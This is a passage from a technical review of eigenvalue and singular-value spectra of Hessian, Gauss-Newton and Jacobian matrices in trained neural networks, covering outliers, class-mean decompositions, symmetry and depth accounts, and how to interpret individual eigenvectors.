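has the same nonzero eigenvalues as $JJ^\top$. If $q$ is one of its eigenvectors, the corresponding left singular vector of $J$ is $(I\otimes WM^{-1/2})\,q$. A Lanczos vector now has 655,360 entries and takes 2.6 MB. Lin ran the method on one weight matrix in each layer at a time, and found 25 singular vectors for each.

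The shortcut extends to the Gauss-Newton matrix, since replacing $M$ on each example with $W^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top)W$ includes the output curvature. The replacement is also 640 by 640, but it differs between examples.

### Choices that change the answer

Lin distinguishes the flattened kernel, which has a row for every pair of example and class, from the per-class kernel, which uses the gradients of only one logit. With $C$ classes, the per-class kernel is $C$ times smaller in each dimension, but it leaves out how a weight change affects the other classes. PyTorch's tutorial has a "trace" option that sums the per-class kernels into one with a single entry per pair of inputs. The eigenvectors of this kernel do not correspond to single directions in parameter space, because each class has its own gradient and the sum does not combine gradients from different classes.

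Novak and colleagues note that some earlier studies saved time by using the gradient of the sum of all the logits. They describe the result as the sum of the per-class kernels, but it also includes products between the gradients of different classes' logits. A more serious problem for a softmax classifier is that softmax ignores the average logit, and a kernel built from summed logits measures only how sensitive that average is.

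The gradient of each example's loss also gives one row per example, and Bright-Thonney and colleagues use it in their optimiser. On MNIST, a competing method that decomposes the gradients of all ten outputs took about ten times as long. But the squared singular values of the matrix of loss gradients are eigenvalues of the empirical Fisher matrix, which is a poor substitute for $G$ in a well-trained classifier.

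**Logits or probabilities.** The derivative of the softmax probabilities with respect to the logits is $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$, the same matrix as the output curvature $S$. The gradients of the probabilities are therefore the rows of $SJ$, while the Gauss-Newton weighting gives $S^{1/2}J$. Consider again the logistic regression with inputs $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, whose probabilities for the correct label are 0.99 and 0.5:

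| Rows | Singular value along $\theta_1$ | Singular value along $\theta_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Logits, $J$ | 2 | 1 |
| Gauss-Newton weighting, $S^{1/2}J$ | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Probability of label 1, $SJ$ | 0.020 | 0.25 |

The logit version ranks the confident example first, while the probability version makes it more than ten times weaker than the uncertain one. Each example's probabilities also sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero, and with ten classes at least a tenth of the eigenvalues are exactly zero. *Spectral Estimation with Free Decompression* (2025) reports that 10% of the kernel eigenvalues of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 were about $10^{-14}$, and attributes them to the class structure. A constraint like this would produce that same share.

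Centring over classes subtracts the class average from each example's logits. This removes the shared shift that softmax ignores, so it is a natural choice for a softmax classifier. Centring over examples subtracts the average row, which removes a weight change's common effect on all examples. That effect otherwise often dominates the leading singular vector. Centring over examples suits a search for features that distinguish one input from another, but $v_k$ then no longer describes the full change in the outputs.

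The total kernel is the sum of the layers' kernels, but its eigenvectors are not a simple combination of theirs. In a one-layer transformer without normalisation, Lin found that the kernels of different layers differed by orders of magnitude, so the largest kernel determined the leading eigenvectors of the total. Lin therefore decomposed each layer separately. Each decomposition shows how the outputs respond when only that layer's weights change.

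The SVD gives patterns over only the examples in the sample, and the spectrum also depends on that sample. *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* found that the normalised top eigenvalue of the kernel settled only at around 5,000 examples. In *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024), Belrose and Scherlis decomposed the output gradients of an untrained digit classifier with 4,810 parameters. Changing only the inputs, they found 597 extremely small singular values on images of digits and 65 on white noise.

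### Signs and rotations

Changing the signs of both $u_k$ and $v_k$ leaves $u_kv_k^\top$ the same, so the SVD does not determine whether a step along $v_k$ raises or lowers a given logit. The two signs must still match, and decomposing $JJ^\top$ and $J^\top J$ separately may pair a left vector with the negative of its right vector. Computing $v_k$ from $u_k$ avoids this.

Equal singular values leave more freedom in the choice of singular vectors, and they always occur in the last layer of a classifier. If the last layer computes $f=Wh$, the gradient of logit $c$ with respect to $W$ is $h$ in row $c$ and zero elsewhere. With ten classes, the flattened kernel for $W$ therefore consists of ten identical copies, one per class, of the matrix of inner products $h_i^\top h_j$ between examples. Every singular value occurs ten times, so the vectors a program returns are arbitrary mixtures of the ten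 classes, and only the space they span is determined. In exact arithmetic, Lanczos iteration from one starting vector would find only one vector in each of these spaces, and any others would come from rounding errors, so the Gram matrix is safer here. Weighting by the output curvature usually removes the repetition because it gives the classes different weights.

As with the Hessian, individual singular vectors are unreliable when their singular values are nearly equal, so it is better to compare whole subspaces by their overlap.

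### Other decompositions with the same name

Three other matrices in the study of neural networks have singular value decompositions that are easy to confuse with that of $J$.

| Matrix | Directions or patterns in its SVD | Meaning of a singular value |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural gradients | Parameter directions, paired with patterns over examples and classes | Change in the outputs per unit step |
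| One layer's weight matrix | Patterns in the layer's input, paired with patterns in its output | Amplification by the layer |
| Parameter updates during training | Parameter directions, paired with time courses | Amount of movement during training |
| Final parameters differentiated by initial ones | Directions at the start, paired with directions at the end | Stretching of a small change by training |

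A weight matrix can be decomposed without any data, and the result does not depend on the other layers. The two decompositions are exactly related in a network with two weight matrices and no nonlinearity, $f = W_2W_1x$. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (2026) shows that, for suitably uniform inputs, each nonzero eigenvalue of the kernel is proportional to the sum of a squared singular value of $W_1$ and a squared singular value of $W_2$. With the weights $a=b=1$ and the inputs 1 and 2, this gives $5(1+1) = 10$, as before. No such formula relates the two decompositions in a nonlinear network.

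The forum post *Performing an SVD on a time-series matrix of gradient updates* collected the loss gradient at each step of two epochs of training on MNIST and computed the SVD of random samples of 400 gradients. On average, 92.5 singular values exceeded a tenth of the largest. Commenters asked whether the author had subtracted the mean first, which also affects the SVD of $J$, and whether the few large singular values only reflected larger gradients early in training. The second problem cannot arise for $J$ at a single point, because its rows have no order in time.

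Parameters can move a long way in a direction without changing the outputs much. *Mode Dynamics* (Honarvar, 2026) therefore decomposes the updates and then multiplies each resulting direction by $J$, using a Jacobian-vector product. For Pythia-70M, a public language model, it used 50 updates between saved checkpoints. The five directions with the largest effect on the outputs accounted for 73% of the variance in the change in logits on new text, compared with 13% for the five with the most movement. The top 20 accounted for 97%, but the most likely token under the reconstructed logits never matched the real model's. Honarvar evaluated $J$ along the whole path. Using $J$ from the start of training instead gave a worse prediction than a constant, so a decomposition of $J$ at one point does not describe the rest of training.

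Belrose and Scherlis differentiated through all of training for their 4,810-parameter classifier, which gave a square matrix describing how a small change to the initial parameters affects the final ones. About 3,000 of its singular values were very close to 1, so training left changes in those directions almost unaltered. On a quadratic loss with Hessian $H$, gradient flow for time $t$ multiplies the initial change by $e^{-Ht}$, which is exactly 1 along a direction of zero curvature. A singular value of 1 in Belrose and Scherlis's matrix therefore corresponds roughly to a value near zero in $J$.

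## What do the spectra of trained classifiers look like, and why?

In a typical trained classifier, most eigenvalues of the Hessian lie close to zero and a few are much larger. Researchers call the eigenvalues near zero the bulk and the isolated large ones the outliers. There are often about as many outliers as classes.

### The bulk and the outliers

In 2016, Levent Sagun, Léon Bottou and Yann LeCun computed every Hessian eigenvalue of some small networks. Many eigenvalues were near zero, even at the random initial weights, and the few large ones seemed to depend on the data.

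Sagun and colleagues tested that dependence in 2017. They drew points from $k$ Gaussian clusters in a 100-dimensional space and trained networks with two hidden layers of 30 units to classify the points by cluster. With $k$ between 2 and 50, the networks had between 4,022 and 5,510 parameters. In a plot of the ordered eigenvalues, a visible gap separated the largest from the rest, and the number above the gap matched the number of classes.

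However, the count depends on where one makes the cut. Sagun and colleagues compared three rules: cut at the largest difference between neighbouring eigenvalues, at the largest ratio between them, or at the bend in the plot. For ReLU networks trained with gradient descent, the rules gave these numbers of outliers:

| Classes | Largest difference | Largest ratio | Bend in the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
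| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 10 | 11 | 12 | 10 |
| 20 | 4 | 21 | 21 |
| 50 | 50 | 51 | 49 |

Counting outliers by the bend gives the number of classes to within one, but counting by the largest difference gives only 4 outliers for 20 classes. With tanh units instead of ReLU, the largest difference gave 2 or 3 outliers for 2, 5, 10 and 20 classes, and Sagun and colleagues recorded no bend. The number of outliers therefore often matches the number of classes, but not always.

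Two further experiments separated the effect of the data from that of the network. On 1,000 MNIST digits, networks with 10, 30, 50 and 70 hidden units had nearly the same large eigenvalues, so the extra parameters only added eigenvalues to the bulk. In a small convolutional network, training with batches of 512 instead of 10 made the outliers larger but did not change their number.

These networks were tiny, and the pattern might have disappeared at full size. Papyan's *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) plotted the spectrum of VGG11, which has 28 million parameters, after training it on each of three ten-class image datasets. Each spectrum had a bulk around zero and about ten outliers, on both the training and test images.

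Papyan then compared the spectrum of the full Hessian with the spectra of the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ and the residual term, for VGG11 trained on MNIST. The outliers appeared in the spectrum of $G$ but not in that of the residual term, and removing the residual term made the bulk much narrower. So in this network the outliers come from the behavioural gradients, while most of the spread of the bulk comes from the second derivatives of the logits, weighted by the remaining errors.

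### Why class means produce outliers

Papyan (2019), in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, traced the outliers to averages of the behavioural gradients. The argument starts from the rows of $B^\top J$, whose outer products add up to $G$. Apart from its sign, the row for class $c'$ on a given example is $\sqrt{p_{c'}}$ times the gradient that the loss would have if the example's label were $c'$. A photograph of a cat in a ten-class dataset therefore has ten such gradients, one for the label "cat" and nine for wrong labels. For the mean loss over $N$ examples,

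$$G = \frac1N\sum_{n}\sum_{c'} p_{nc'}\; g_{nc'}\,g_{nc'}^\top$$

where $g_{nc'}$ is the gradient of the loss on example $n$ with assumed label $c'$. No mean has been subtracted from the gradients, so $G$ is a matrix of second moments and not a covariance matrix. If the gradients have a large common component, it appears in $G$ as a large eigenvalue.

Papyan's 2020 version of the calculation goes as follows, with every average weighted by the probabilities $p_{nc'}$:

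1. Group the gradients by true class $c$ and assumed label $c'$. With $C$ classes there are $C^2$ groups. Compute the mean of each.
2. For each true class, average the means of its $C-1$ wrong-label groups. This gives one class mean per class.
3. Write each wrong-label gradient as its class mean, plus the difference between its group's mean and the class mean, plus its own difference from the group's mean.

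The cross terms cancel, and $G$ becomes a sum of four matrices:

$$G = G_{\text{class}} + G_{\text{cross}} + G_{\text{within}} + G_{\text{true}}$$

$G_{\text{class}}$ contains the class means and has rank at most $C$. $G_{\text{cross}}$ contains the differences between groups of the same class. These differences average to zero within each class, so $G_{\text{cross}}$ has rank at most $C(C-2)$. $G_{\text{within}}$ contains the scatter between examples. $G_{\text{true}}$ contains the means for the correct labels, which are ordinary loss gradients averaged over a class and are close to zero after training.

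$G_{\text{true}}$ is also small because each example's gradients, weighted by the probabilities of their labels, sum to zero. The mean gradient for the correct label is therefore a negative multiple of the class mean. If the total probability of the wrong labels averages $\varepsilon$ over the examples in class $c$, the class's part of $G_{\text{true}}$ is $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ times its part of $G_{\text{class}}$, or about 1% when $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

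A small invented case shows why subtracting the means removes the outliers. Take three classes, two wrong labels for each class and two examples for each combination, which gives 12 gradients. Give them equal weight, leave out the correct labels, and build each gradient from perpendicular pieces:

- length 3 along a direction that all 12 gradients share
- length 3 along a direction that belongs to the true class
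- length 0.6 along another direction that belongs to the true class, with a plus sign for one wrong label and a minus sign for the other
- length 0.1 along one more shared direction, with a plus sign for one example and a minus sign for the other

The average of the 12 outer products has these nonzero eigenvalues:

| Subtracted from each gradient | Remaining nonzero eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12, 3, 3, 0.12, 0.12, 0.12, 0.01 |
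| The mean of all 12 | 3, 3, 0.12, 0.12, 0.12, 0.01 |
| The mean of its class | 0.12, 0.12, 0.12, 0.01 |
| The mean of its group | 0.01 |

The same thing happens in general because the average of a set of squared numbers is the square of the numbers' mean plus their variance. Along a direction in which the class means have large components, the squared mean dominates, and subtracting it leaves only the variance. The invented spectrum has the shape Papyan describes for real classifiers: one eigenvalue above all the others, $C-1$ more outliers, a cluster of roughly $C^2$ smaller eigenvalues, and a main bulk.

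Papyan tested this on VGG11 with 136 CIFAR-10 images per class, using the spectrum of the logarithm of $G$ because the smaller cluster is hard to see on an ordinary scale. Subtracting $G_{\text{class}}$ removed the ten outliers, subtracting $G_{\text{cross}}$ removed the smaller cluster, and subtracting $G_{\text{within}}$ removed the main bulk. The smaller cluster lay below the main bulk, not above it as in the general description. Longer training moved the cluster and the bulk further apart, and a larger sample merged them.

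The decomposition of $G$ is an algebraic identity that holds for any classifier, trained or not, and subtracting a rank-ten matrix can always remove up to ten large eigenvalues if that matrix contains the right directions. The test's empirical finding is that class averages supply those directions, because the class means are long compared with the scatter around them. Papyan's 2019 paper adds that, across several datasets, architectures and sample sizes, the eigenvalues computed from the $C$ class means alone come close to the top $C$ eigenvalues of $G$. This is useful because averaging gradients is much simpler than running an eigenvalue algorithm on $G$.

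### Why there are C outliers and not C²

The group means number $C^2$, so they could in principle produce about $C^2$ outliers. The softmax explains why $C$ of them stand out. Suppose the network is confident and correct on an example of class $c$. Its probabilities are then nearly 1 for class $c$ and 0 elsewhere, and the gradient for a wrong label $c'$ is approximately

$$g_{c'} \approx \nabla_\theta f_c - \nabla_\theta f_{c'}$$

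All the wrong-label gradients of the example contain the term $\nabla_\theta f_c$, so their mean is long. If the behavioural gradients of the $C$ logits are also perpendicular and equally long, and the wrong labels are equally probable, then the curvature along the class mean is $C$ times the curvature along each of the finer directions. The gap between the outliers and the smaller cluster is then tenfold with ten classes and a thousandfold with 1,000.

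At the start of training the probabilities are nearly equal, so the gradient for an assumed label $c'$ is approximately the average behavioural gradient minus $\nabla_\theta f_{c'}$. It therefore depends mainly on the assumed label and much less on the true class. In networks trained on ImageNet, Papyan observed that the group means clustered by assumed label in the first epoch, then by true class from about epoch 10 in VGG16 and about epoch 18 in ResNet50.

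The scatter around the class means also has to be small. In fully connected layers, where each gradient is an outer product of the layer's input and the backpropagated error, Papyan found that the class mean gradient is close to the outer product of the class mean input and the class mean error. In deeper layers, the inputs of different classes were further apart relative to their scatter, so the outliers come partly from how the network has learned to represent the classes.

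Papyan assumes equal numbers of examples per class and leaves regression to future work. In 2019 Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli proposed a related model in which gradients scatter around class-dependent means according to an assumed probability distribution.

### A nearby symmetric network

Arjevani (2026) objects in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* that the class-mean decomposition describes the spectrum after the fact without explaining why the eigenvalues fall into clusters. Arjevani argues that the trained network is close to another configuration whose Hessian is highly symmetric. This symmetry forces some eigenvalues to be exactly equal, and the small differences between the two configurations spread each repeated eigenvalue into a cluster.

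The invented example above has such a symmetry. The inner products between its three class means are

$$\begin{pmatrix}18&9&9\\9&18&9\\9&9&18\end{pmatrix}$$

Relabelling the classes leaves this matrix unchanged. Any $C\times C$ symmetric matrix with that property has one number $a$ on the diagonal and one number $b$ everywhere else, so its eigenvalues are $a+(C-1)b$, once, and $a-b$, repeated $C-1$ times. Here they are 36, 9 and 9, and dividing by the three classes gives the outliers 12, 3 and 3. If one class mean changed slightly, the two outliers at 3 would split into nearby values, each differing from 3 by at most the largest singular value of the change in the matrix. On this view, the $C-1$ similar outliers in a real classifier come from a single repeated eigenvalue, which splits because the classes are not exactly symmetric.

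The Hessian has a symmetry if some change of coordinates $g$ in parameter space satisfies $g^\top Hg = H$. If $g$ also preserves lengths, it can force repeated eigenvalues. Arjevani's simplest case is a network with three weight matrices, trained on two Gaussian classes centred at $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$. Swapping the two input coordinates leaves this data distribution unchanged. At the minima that Arjevani studied, swapping the two columns of a perturbation to the first weight matrix also leaves the Hessian unchanged. At most of these minima, no reordering or rescaling of the hidden units leaves the weights unchanged, so the Hessian's symmetry does not come from these usual symmetries of a ReLU network.

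Without biases in the last layer, symmetries of this kind force this network's six nonzero eigenvalues into three equal pairs. With the biases restored, one pair stays equal and the other four eigenvalues all differ. The largest pair splits into two separate outliers.

For $k$ classes, Arjevani places the Gaussian centres at random and compares the network with one trained on the nearest set of perpendicular centres. With perpendicular centres, only $2k-1$ eigenvalues stay well above zero, and one of them has multiplicity $k-1$. Moving the centres back to their random positions splits that eigenvalue into $k-1$ separate outliers. This gives a reason why Sagun and colleagues found roughly as many outliers as classes with data of the same type.

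The strongest evidence that classes cannot be the whole explanation comes from a regression problem, which has no classes. Arjevani trained networks with a single output to predict the sum of the positive parts of $d$ Gaussian inputs. The Hessian again had clusters and outliers, and the number of outliers grew in proportion to $d$. Arjevani also notes that the large group of near-zero eigenvalues persists when there are more examples than parameters, where the bound on the rank of $G$ does not imply them.

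The evidence on real data is weaker than the exact results, which concern explicit minima of small, idealised problems. Arjevani trained a network with three weight matrices on MNIST and looked for the approximate symmetry between the ten digits. The eigenvalues fell into narrow bands, but only when lengths in parameter space were measured with an inner product chosen to respect that symmetry. With ordinary Euclidean lengths, the bands spread into wider clusters. For one of the two parts of the network tested, Arjevani also fitted a change of coordinates to improve the match, so the bands there are narrow partly because of the fit.

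### Depth in linear networks

*Depth, Not Data* (Deng, Liao et al., 2026) shows that a split spectrum can also arise from depth. Its network multiplies the input by $L$ weight matrices with no nonlinearity and is trained under squared error. The target is a matrix with $r$ equal nonzero singular values, and the inputs are whitened, so they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Earlier theoretical work had attributed large Hessian eigenvalues to unequal variances in the data, which whitening removes.

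After enough training from a suitably balanced start, the nonzero eigenvalues consist of $r^2$ large ones and $(d_*+d_L-2r)\,r$ that are about $L$ times smaller. Here $d_L$ is the number of outputs, and $d_*$ is the smaller of the numbers of inputs and outputs.

The factor $L$ comes from the number of layers that can change a given part of the input-output map. If the target uses both a given input direction and a given output direction, a small change to any of the $L$ matrices can alter the effect of that input on that output, and the $L$ contributions to the curvature add up. If the target uses only the output direction, nothing from that input passes beyond the first matrix, so only a change to the first matrix has an effect. If the target uses only the input direction, only a change to the last matrix does. With three matrices, four inputs, four outputs and a target of rank 2, scaled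 so that all singular values are 1, there are four eigenvalues of 3 and eight eigenvalues of 1. In simulations with two to seven matrices, the measured ratio was close to $L$.

The paper's title overstates its theorem. Deng and colleagues say that unbalanced data is enough to produce a split, and claim only that it isn't necessary. The data also matter through the rank of the target. If the target uses every input and output direction, the formula puts no eigenvalues in the smaller group, and the split disappears at any depth. The gap is modest too, a factor of seven for a network with seven weight matrices.

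### Compatible explanations and possible tests

Papyan's decomposition is an identity, so Arjevani's symmetry cannot contradict it. The decomposition identifies the vectors that produce the outliers, and the symmetry explains why several outliers have similar sizes. Neural collapse, which Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described in 2020, connects the two. Late in training, the last-layer activations of each class concentrate at their class mean, and the class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and equally far apart. Arjevani analysed a simplified model in which the last-layer activations are free parameters. In this model, all permutations of the classes, and of the examples within each class, act as length-preserving symmetries only if the activations of each class have collapsed to their mean and the class means are equally long.

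An experiment could still test whether symmetry causes the similar outliers in a particular network, by moving the class centres gradually from random positions to perpendicular ones, retraining at each stage, and tracking the $C-1$ secondary outliers. Under Arjevani's account, these should converge to a single value. Papyan's account is compatible with either result, because the class means would give nearly correct outliers at every stage. A classifier whose outliers remained after subtracting the class means would count against Papyan's account.

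Under the depth account, a ten-class problem whose target has rank 10 would have 100 large eigenvalues in a deep linear network, not 10. Sagun and colleagues found counts near the number of classes, but they used ReLU units and cross-entropy, to which the theorem does not apply. The calculation above indicates that softmax favours one direction per class, while squared error treats all output directions equally. The clearest test would be to train networks of different depths on the same data with the same loss. If depth is the main cause, the ratio of the outliers to the next cluster should grow in proportion to the number of layers. If it instead followed the number of classes and barely changed with depth, class means would be the better explanation.

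### The spectrum of a language model

A language model has thousands of classes, and they are very unbalanced because some tokens are much more common than others. The 150-million-parameter model of Meterez and colleagues has a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. They trained it separately with batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences, and used the deep Lanczos runs described earlier to compute spectra after 10%, 50% and 100% of training. The spectra changed little between the halfway point and the end.

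With batch sizes of 1 and 64, the ordered eigenvalues had a clear break at around the 8,192nd, so the number of large eigenvalues again followed the number of classes. These 8,192 directions, which Meterez and colleagues call the head of the spectrum, are about 0.005% of the directions in parameter space. The corresponding eigenvectors lay mostly in the unembedding layer, the last weight matrix, which turns the model's internal vector into one logit per token. Meterez and colleagues connect this to neural collapse.

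This effect disappeared at batch size 1,024. Meterez and colleagues attribute this to Adam, the optimiser they used, which divides each parameter's step by an estimate of the typical size of its gradient. Dividing each row of the Hessian by the corresponding estimate gives the preconditioned Hessian, which governs the stability of training with Adam. They argue that this division completely cancels the unembedding layer's large curvature when batches are large, but only reduces it to its square root when batches are small.

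Beyond the head, the $i$-th largest eigenvalue is roughly proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, a power law with $\alpha$ about 0.96 for $G$ and about 0.65 for the Hessian. The eigenvectors in this tail were spread over all layer types, roughly in proportion to each type's number of parameters. Changing the batch size or applying Adam's rescaling multiplied the tail by a constant but left its shape the same. The match was closest for $G$, between the 100,000th and the 10 millionth eigenvalue.

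With an exponent this close to 1, the small eigenvalues in the tail matter collectively. At $\alpha = 0.96$, the eigenvalues ranked between one million and ten million add up to about 10% more than those ranked between 100,000 and one million. Each direction has little curvature, but the total over each tenfold range of ranks doesn't shrink as rank increases, at least over the range the computation could resolve. Describing the spectrum as a few outliers above a bulk of negligible eigenvalues therefore omits much of this model's curvature.

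The class-mean account fits the size and location of this spectrum's head. It does not obviously explain why the tail has the same shape across batch sizes, and neither do the other two accounts as they stand. Meterez and colleagues measured this shape but did not derive it.

### When the Gauss-Newton matrix can replace the Hessian

$G$ is often more convenient than the Hessian because it needs only first derivatives of the network. How well it substitutes for the Hessian depends on the part of the spectrum, but it is a good substitute for the largest eigenvalues of a trained network's ordinary, unrescaled Hessian. In Papyan's test on VGG11, $G$ contained all of the Hessian's outliers. In the language model, Meterez and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalues of the two matrices agreed at every batch size. Dangel and colleagues found that the top ten eigenvectors also agreed in a smaller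 convolutional network after the first phase of training. Meterez and colleagues compared only eigenvalues, so their result doesn't establish that the two matrices have the same leading eigenvectors in a language model.

Substituting $G$ for the Hessian fails more often in the tail. Based on the fitted exponents, the eigenvalues of $G$ fall by a factor of about 83 between the 100,000th and the 10 millionth, and those of the Hessian by about 20. The matrices differ only by the residual term, so it must be substantial at these ranks. The tails of the unrescaled matrices agreed best at batch size 1,024, and for smaller batches $G$ poorly approximates how quickly the Hessian's small eigenvalues decline. This is consistent with Papyan's finding that much of the bulk's width comes from the residual term.

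After Adam's rescaling, the agreement between $G$ and the Hessian depends differently on batch size. The two agreed best in the head with batches of 1 and 64, and in the tail with batches of 1,024. At batch size 1,024, the Hessian had extreme outliers of both signs, and its negative eigenvalues were much larger in magnitude than its positive ones, whereas at batch size 64 the two were about equally large. $G$ cannot reproduce negative eigenvalues.

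The eigenvectors of these outliers lay almost entirely in the first weight matrix of each block's feed-forward part. Meterez and colleagues suspect the cause is nearly dead neurons, which are active on very few inputs. Their gradients are almost always zero, so Adam's estimate of the typical gradient size shrinks towards zero, and dividing by it makes a modest curvature very large. If that is right, the outliers reflect how Adam scales a few neurons more than the shape of the loss, and they would not be as large in the ordinary Hessian.

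In ReLU networks, automatic differentiation misses the curvature at the kinks, which belongs to the residual term. A comparison based on automatic differentiation can therefore make $G$ look closer to the Hessian than it is.

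## What do the individual directions represent?

The leading directions of a trained classifier often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as part of the boundary between two classes or a grammatical category in a language model. But a single direction can blend several features, because eigenvectors and singular vectors must be perpendicular even when the network's learned features are not.

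### Scoring the examples

Each singular value of $J$ has a corresponding pattern $u$ over examples and classes and a direction $v$ in parameter space. The pattern is easier to interpret. We can sort the examples by their entries in $u$ for one class and look for what the examples at each end of the list have in common. Both ends matter because the overall sign is arbitrary.

When all classes are included, each example has $C$ entries instead of one score. Lin reshapes the vector into a table with one row per example and uses the table's leading left singular vector as the scores.

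The scores extend to inputs outside the sample. For a network with one output, $v = J^\top u/s$, so a unit step along $v$ changes the output on a new input $x$ by about

$$\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot v = \frac1s\sum_n u_n\,K(x_n,x)$$

where $K(x_n,x)$ is the inner product of the two behavioural gradients. Lin's score for a new input is the sum without the factor $1/s$. In the two-weight network with inputs 1 and 2, the change is 1.41 for input 1 and 4.24 for input 3, so the direction simply represents the size of the input.

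A unit eigenvector $v$ of the Hessian can also be interpreted by looking at which examples contribute most to its eigenvalue. Example $n$ contributes $v^\top H_n v$ to the eigenvalue of the summed loss, where $H_n$ is the Hessian of the loss on that example alone. *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (2023) finds that groups of training images with easily recognisable patterns have much more curvature along the top eigenvector than random images do. A direction's high curvature may therefore come largely from a small part of the dataset.

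### Locating a direction in the network

The vector $v$ has one entry per weight, which is too many to read, so a common summary is its mass in each layer, the sum of its squared entries there. Since $v$ has length 1, the masses add up to 1. A random direction's mass in a layer equals, on average, that layer's share of the parameters, so that share is the baseline.

*Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2023) examines the Hessian eigenvectors of a small network whose three layers hold about 92.8%, 6% and 1.2% of the parameters. Most eigenvectors with small eigenvalues lay mainly in the first layer, while those with the largest were more concentrated in the later layers. The proposed explanation is that gradients shrink as they pass backwards through the network, which makes the loss flatter in the early layers. The language model of Meterez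 and colleagues fits this pattern, with its leading eigenvectors mostly in the unembedding layer.

How much the output layer dominates the top eigenvectors depends on the problem and the stage of training. *Hessian based analysis of SGD for Deep Nets* (2019) reports that in a network with two hidden layers, the output layer had the largest share of the top eigenvectors' mass on simple problems. On hard problems this was true only early in training, and eventually all three layers contributed almost equally. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) raises the hypothesis that the top eigenvectors are just the weights or biases of the last layer, but leaves open whether they capture anything about feature representation. Measuring each layer's share of the mass isn't enough to find out, because it shows which parameters a direction involves but not how moving along it affects the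 network.

Within a layer, reshaping the vector into the form of the weight matrix can reveal more. *Dissecting Hessian* (Wu, Zhu et al., 2020) did this for the eigenvectors of single layers' Hessian blocks and found that the leading ones were close to $w\bar a^\top$, where $a$ is the layer's input, $\bar a$ is its average, and $w$ is a pattern over the layer's outputs. The Kronecker approximation that K-FAC also uses explains this. Its input factor is the average of $aa^\top$, which is close to a multiple of $\bar a\bar a^\top$ because inputs from ReLU units are never negative.

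In LeNet-5, a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the largest singular value of the reshaped eigenvector was usually much more than half of the matrix's Frobenius norm. *Dissecting Hessian* concludes that these matrices are very close to rank one. If the largest singular value were exactly half the norm, the other singular values would account for three quarters of the squared norm, so the conclusion depends on how far above half it is.

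If the approximation holds, adding $w\bar a^\top$ to the weights adds $(\bar a\cdot a)\,w$ to the layer's output. This pushes the output in the same direction for every input, because $\bar a\cdot a$ is never negative. The input side of such a direction therefore represents the average input rather than a particular feature. Wu and colleagues also found that the leading eigenspaces of some layers overlapped strongly between networks trained from different random starts, even though the networks' weights were nearly perpendicular. The eigenspaces overlap because the networks have similar average inputs. When batch normalisation gives the inputs a mean of zero, the structure often disappears.

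### The decision boundary

The decision boundary of a classifier is the set of inputs for which its two highest logits are equal. Sabanayagam, Behrens and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary*, argued that the top eigenvectors of the Hessian encode this boundary. They used five simulated datasets with two to four classes, and gave the inputs only two coordinates so they could draw the boundary. Their networks had around 100,000 parameters, and they computed the Hessian exactly. At each point of the input plane, they took the gradient of the loss with the network's own prediction as the label, and measured its cosine similarity with each of the top five eigenvectors.

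The leading eigenvectors had cosines close to 1 in magnitude along parts of the boundary, and the sign changed across it. In a three-class dataset, the top eigenvector matched the gradients along the boundary between one pair of classes, and the next matched those along the boundary between another pair. Random directions had cosines of around 0.01.

The change of sign is weaker evidence than it looks. Take two classes, let $z$ be the difference between their logits, and let $p$ be the probability of class 1. The gradient is $-(1-p)\nabla_\theta z$ where the network predicts class 1, and $p\,\nabla_\theta z$ where it predicts class 2. At the boundary $p$ is one half, so the gradient jumps from $-\tfrac12\nabla_\theta z$ to $+\tfrac12\nabla_\theta z$, which changes the sign of its cosine with any fixed vector. Sabanayagam and colleagues sometimes saw a faint version of the same pattern for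 random directions.

The size of the cosine is more informative, and the output curvature explains it. For two classes,

$$G = \sum_n p_n(1-p_n)\,\nabla_\theta z_n\nabla_\theta z_n^\top$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 1/2$, so the training examples nearest the boundary tend to dominate $G$ and its leading eigenvectors. This would also explain why, in every dataset, the top eigenvector matched the section of the boundary between the closest training examples of two classes, and the next eigenvectors matched sections with increasingly large margins.

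The number of outliers in the spectrum also depended on the boundary. On the three-class data, ordinary training gave two outliers. When Sabanayagam and colleagues started training from weights that fitted random labels, the boundary became much more convoluted and the spectrum had more outliers. They also counted the eigenvectors whose average absolute cosine with the training gradients exceeded about 0.01. Averaged over five runs, these made up 5.5% of all eigenvectors after ordinary training and 15.6% after the random-label start. For the MNIST digits 0, 1 and 7, the figures were 3.7% and 10.9%.

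This result complicates the explanation that class means produce the outliers, because the number of classes stayed the same. A likely reason is that examples of one class lie next to several separate stretches of a convoluted boundary, so their gradients differ and the class mean no longer represents them well.

The part of the decision boundary that an eigenvector represents can differ between networks. Sabanayagam and colleagues trained two networks on a two-class checkerboard, and both had similarly wide margins. In one, the top eigenvector covered almost the whole boundary, while in the other, the boundary was split between two eigenvectors. The MNIST boundary can't be drawn directly, so the evidence there comes from two-dimensional projections of the images and is only suggestive.

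### Are the eigenvectors features?

A broader claim, made in AI alignment research in 2022, is that the Hessian's eigenvectors are combinations of the network's features, chosen to be orthogonal. The example given is the function $f(x) = \theta_0+\theta_1x+\theta_2\cos x$, trained to a perfect fit. The behavioural gradient is $(1, x, \cos x)$, so each entry is one of the functions that make up $f$. Up to a constant factor, each entry of the Hessian is the sum over the data of a product of two of these functions, such as $\sum_n x_n\cos x_n$.

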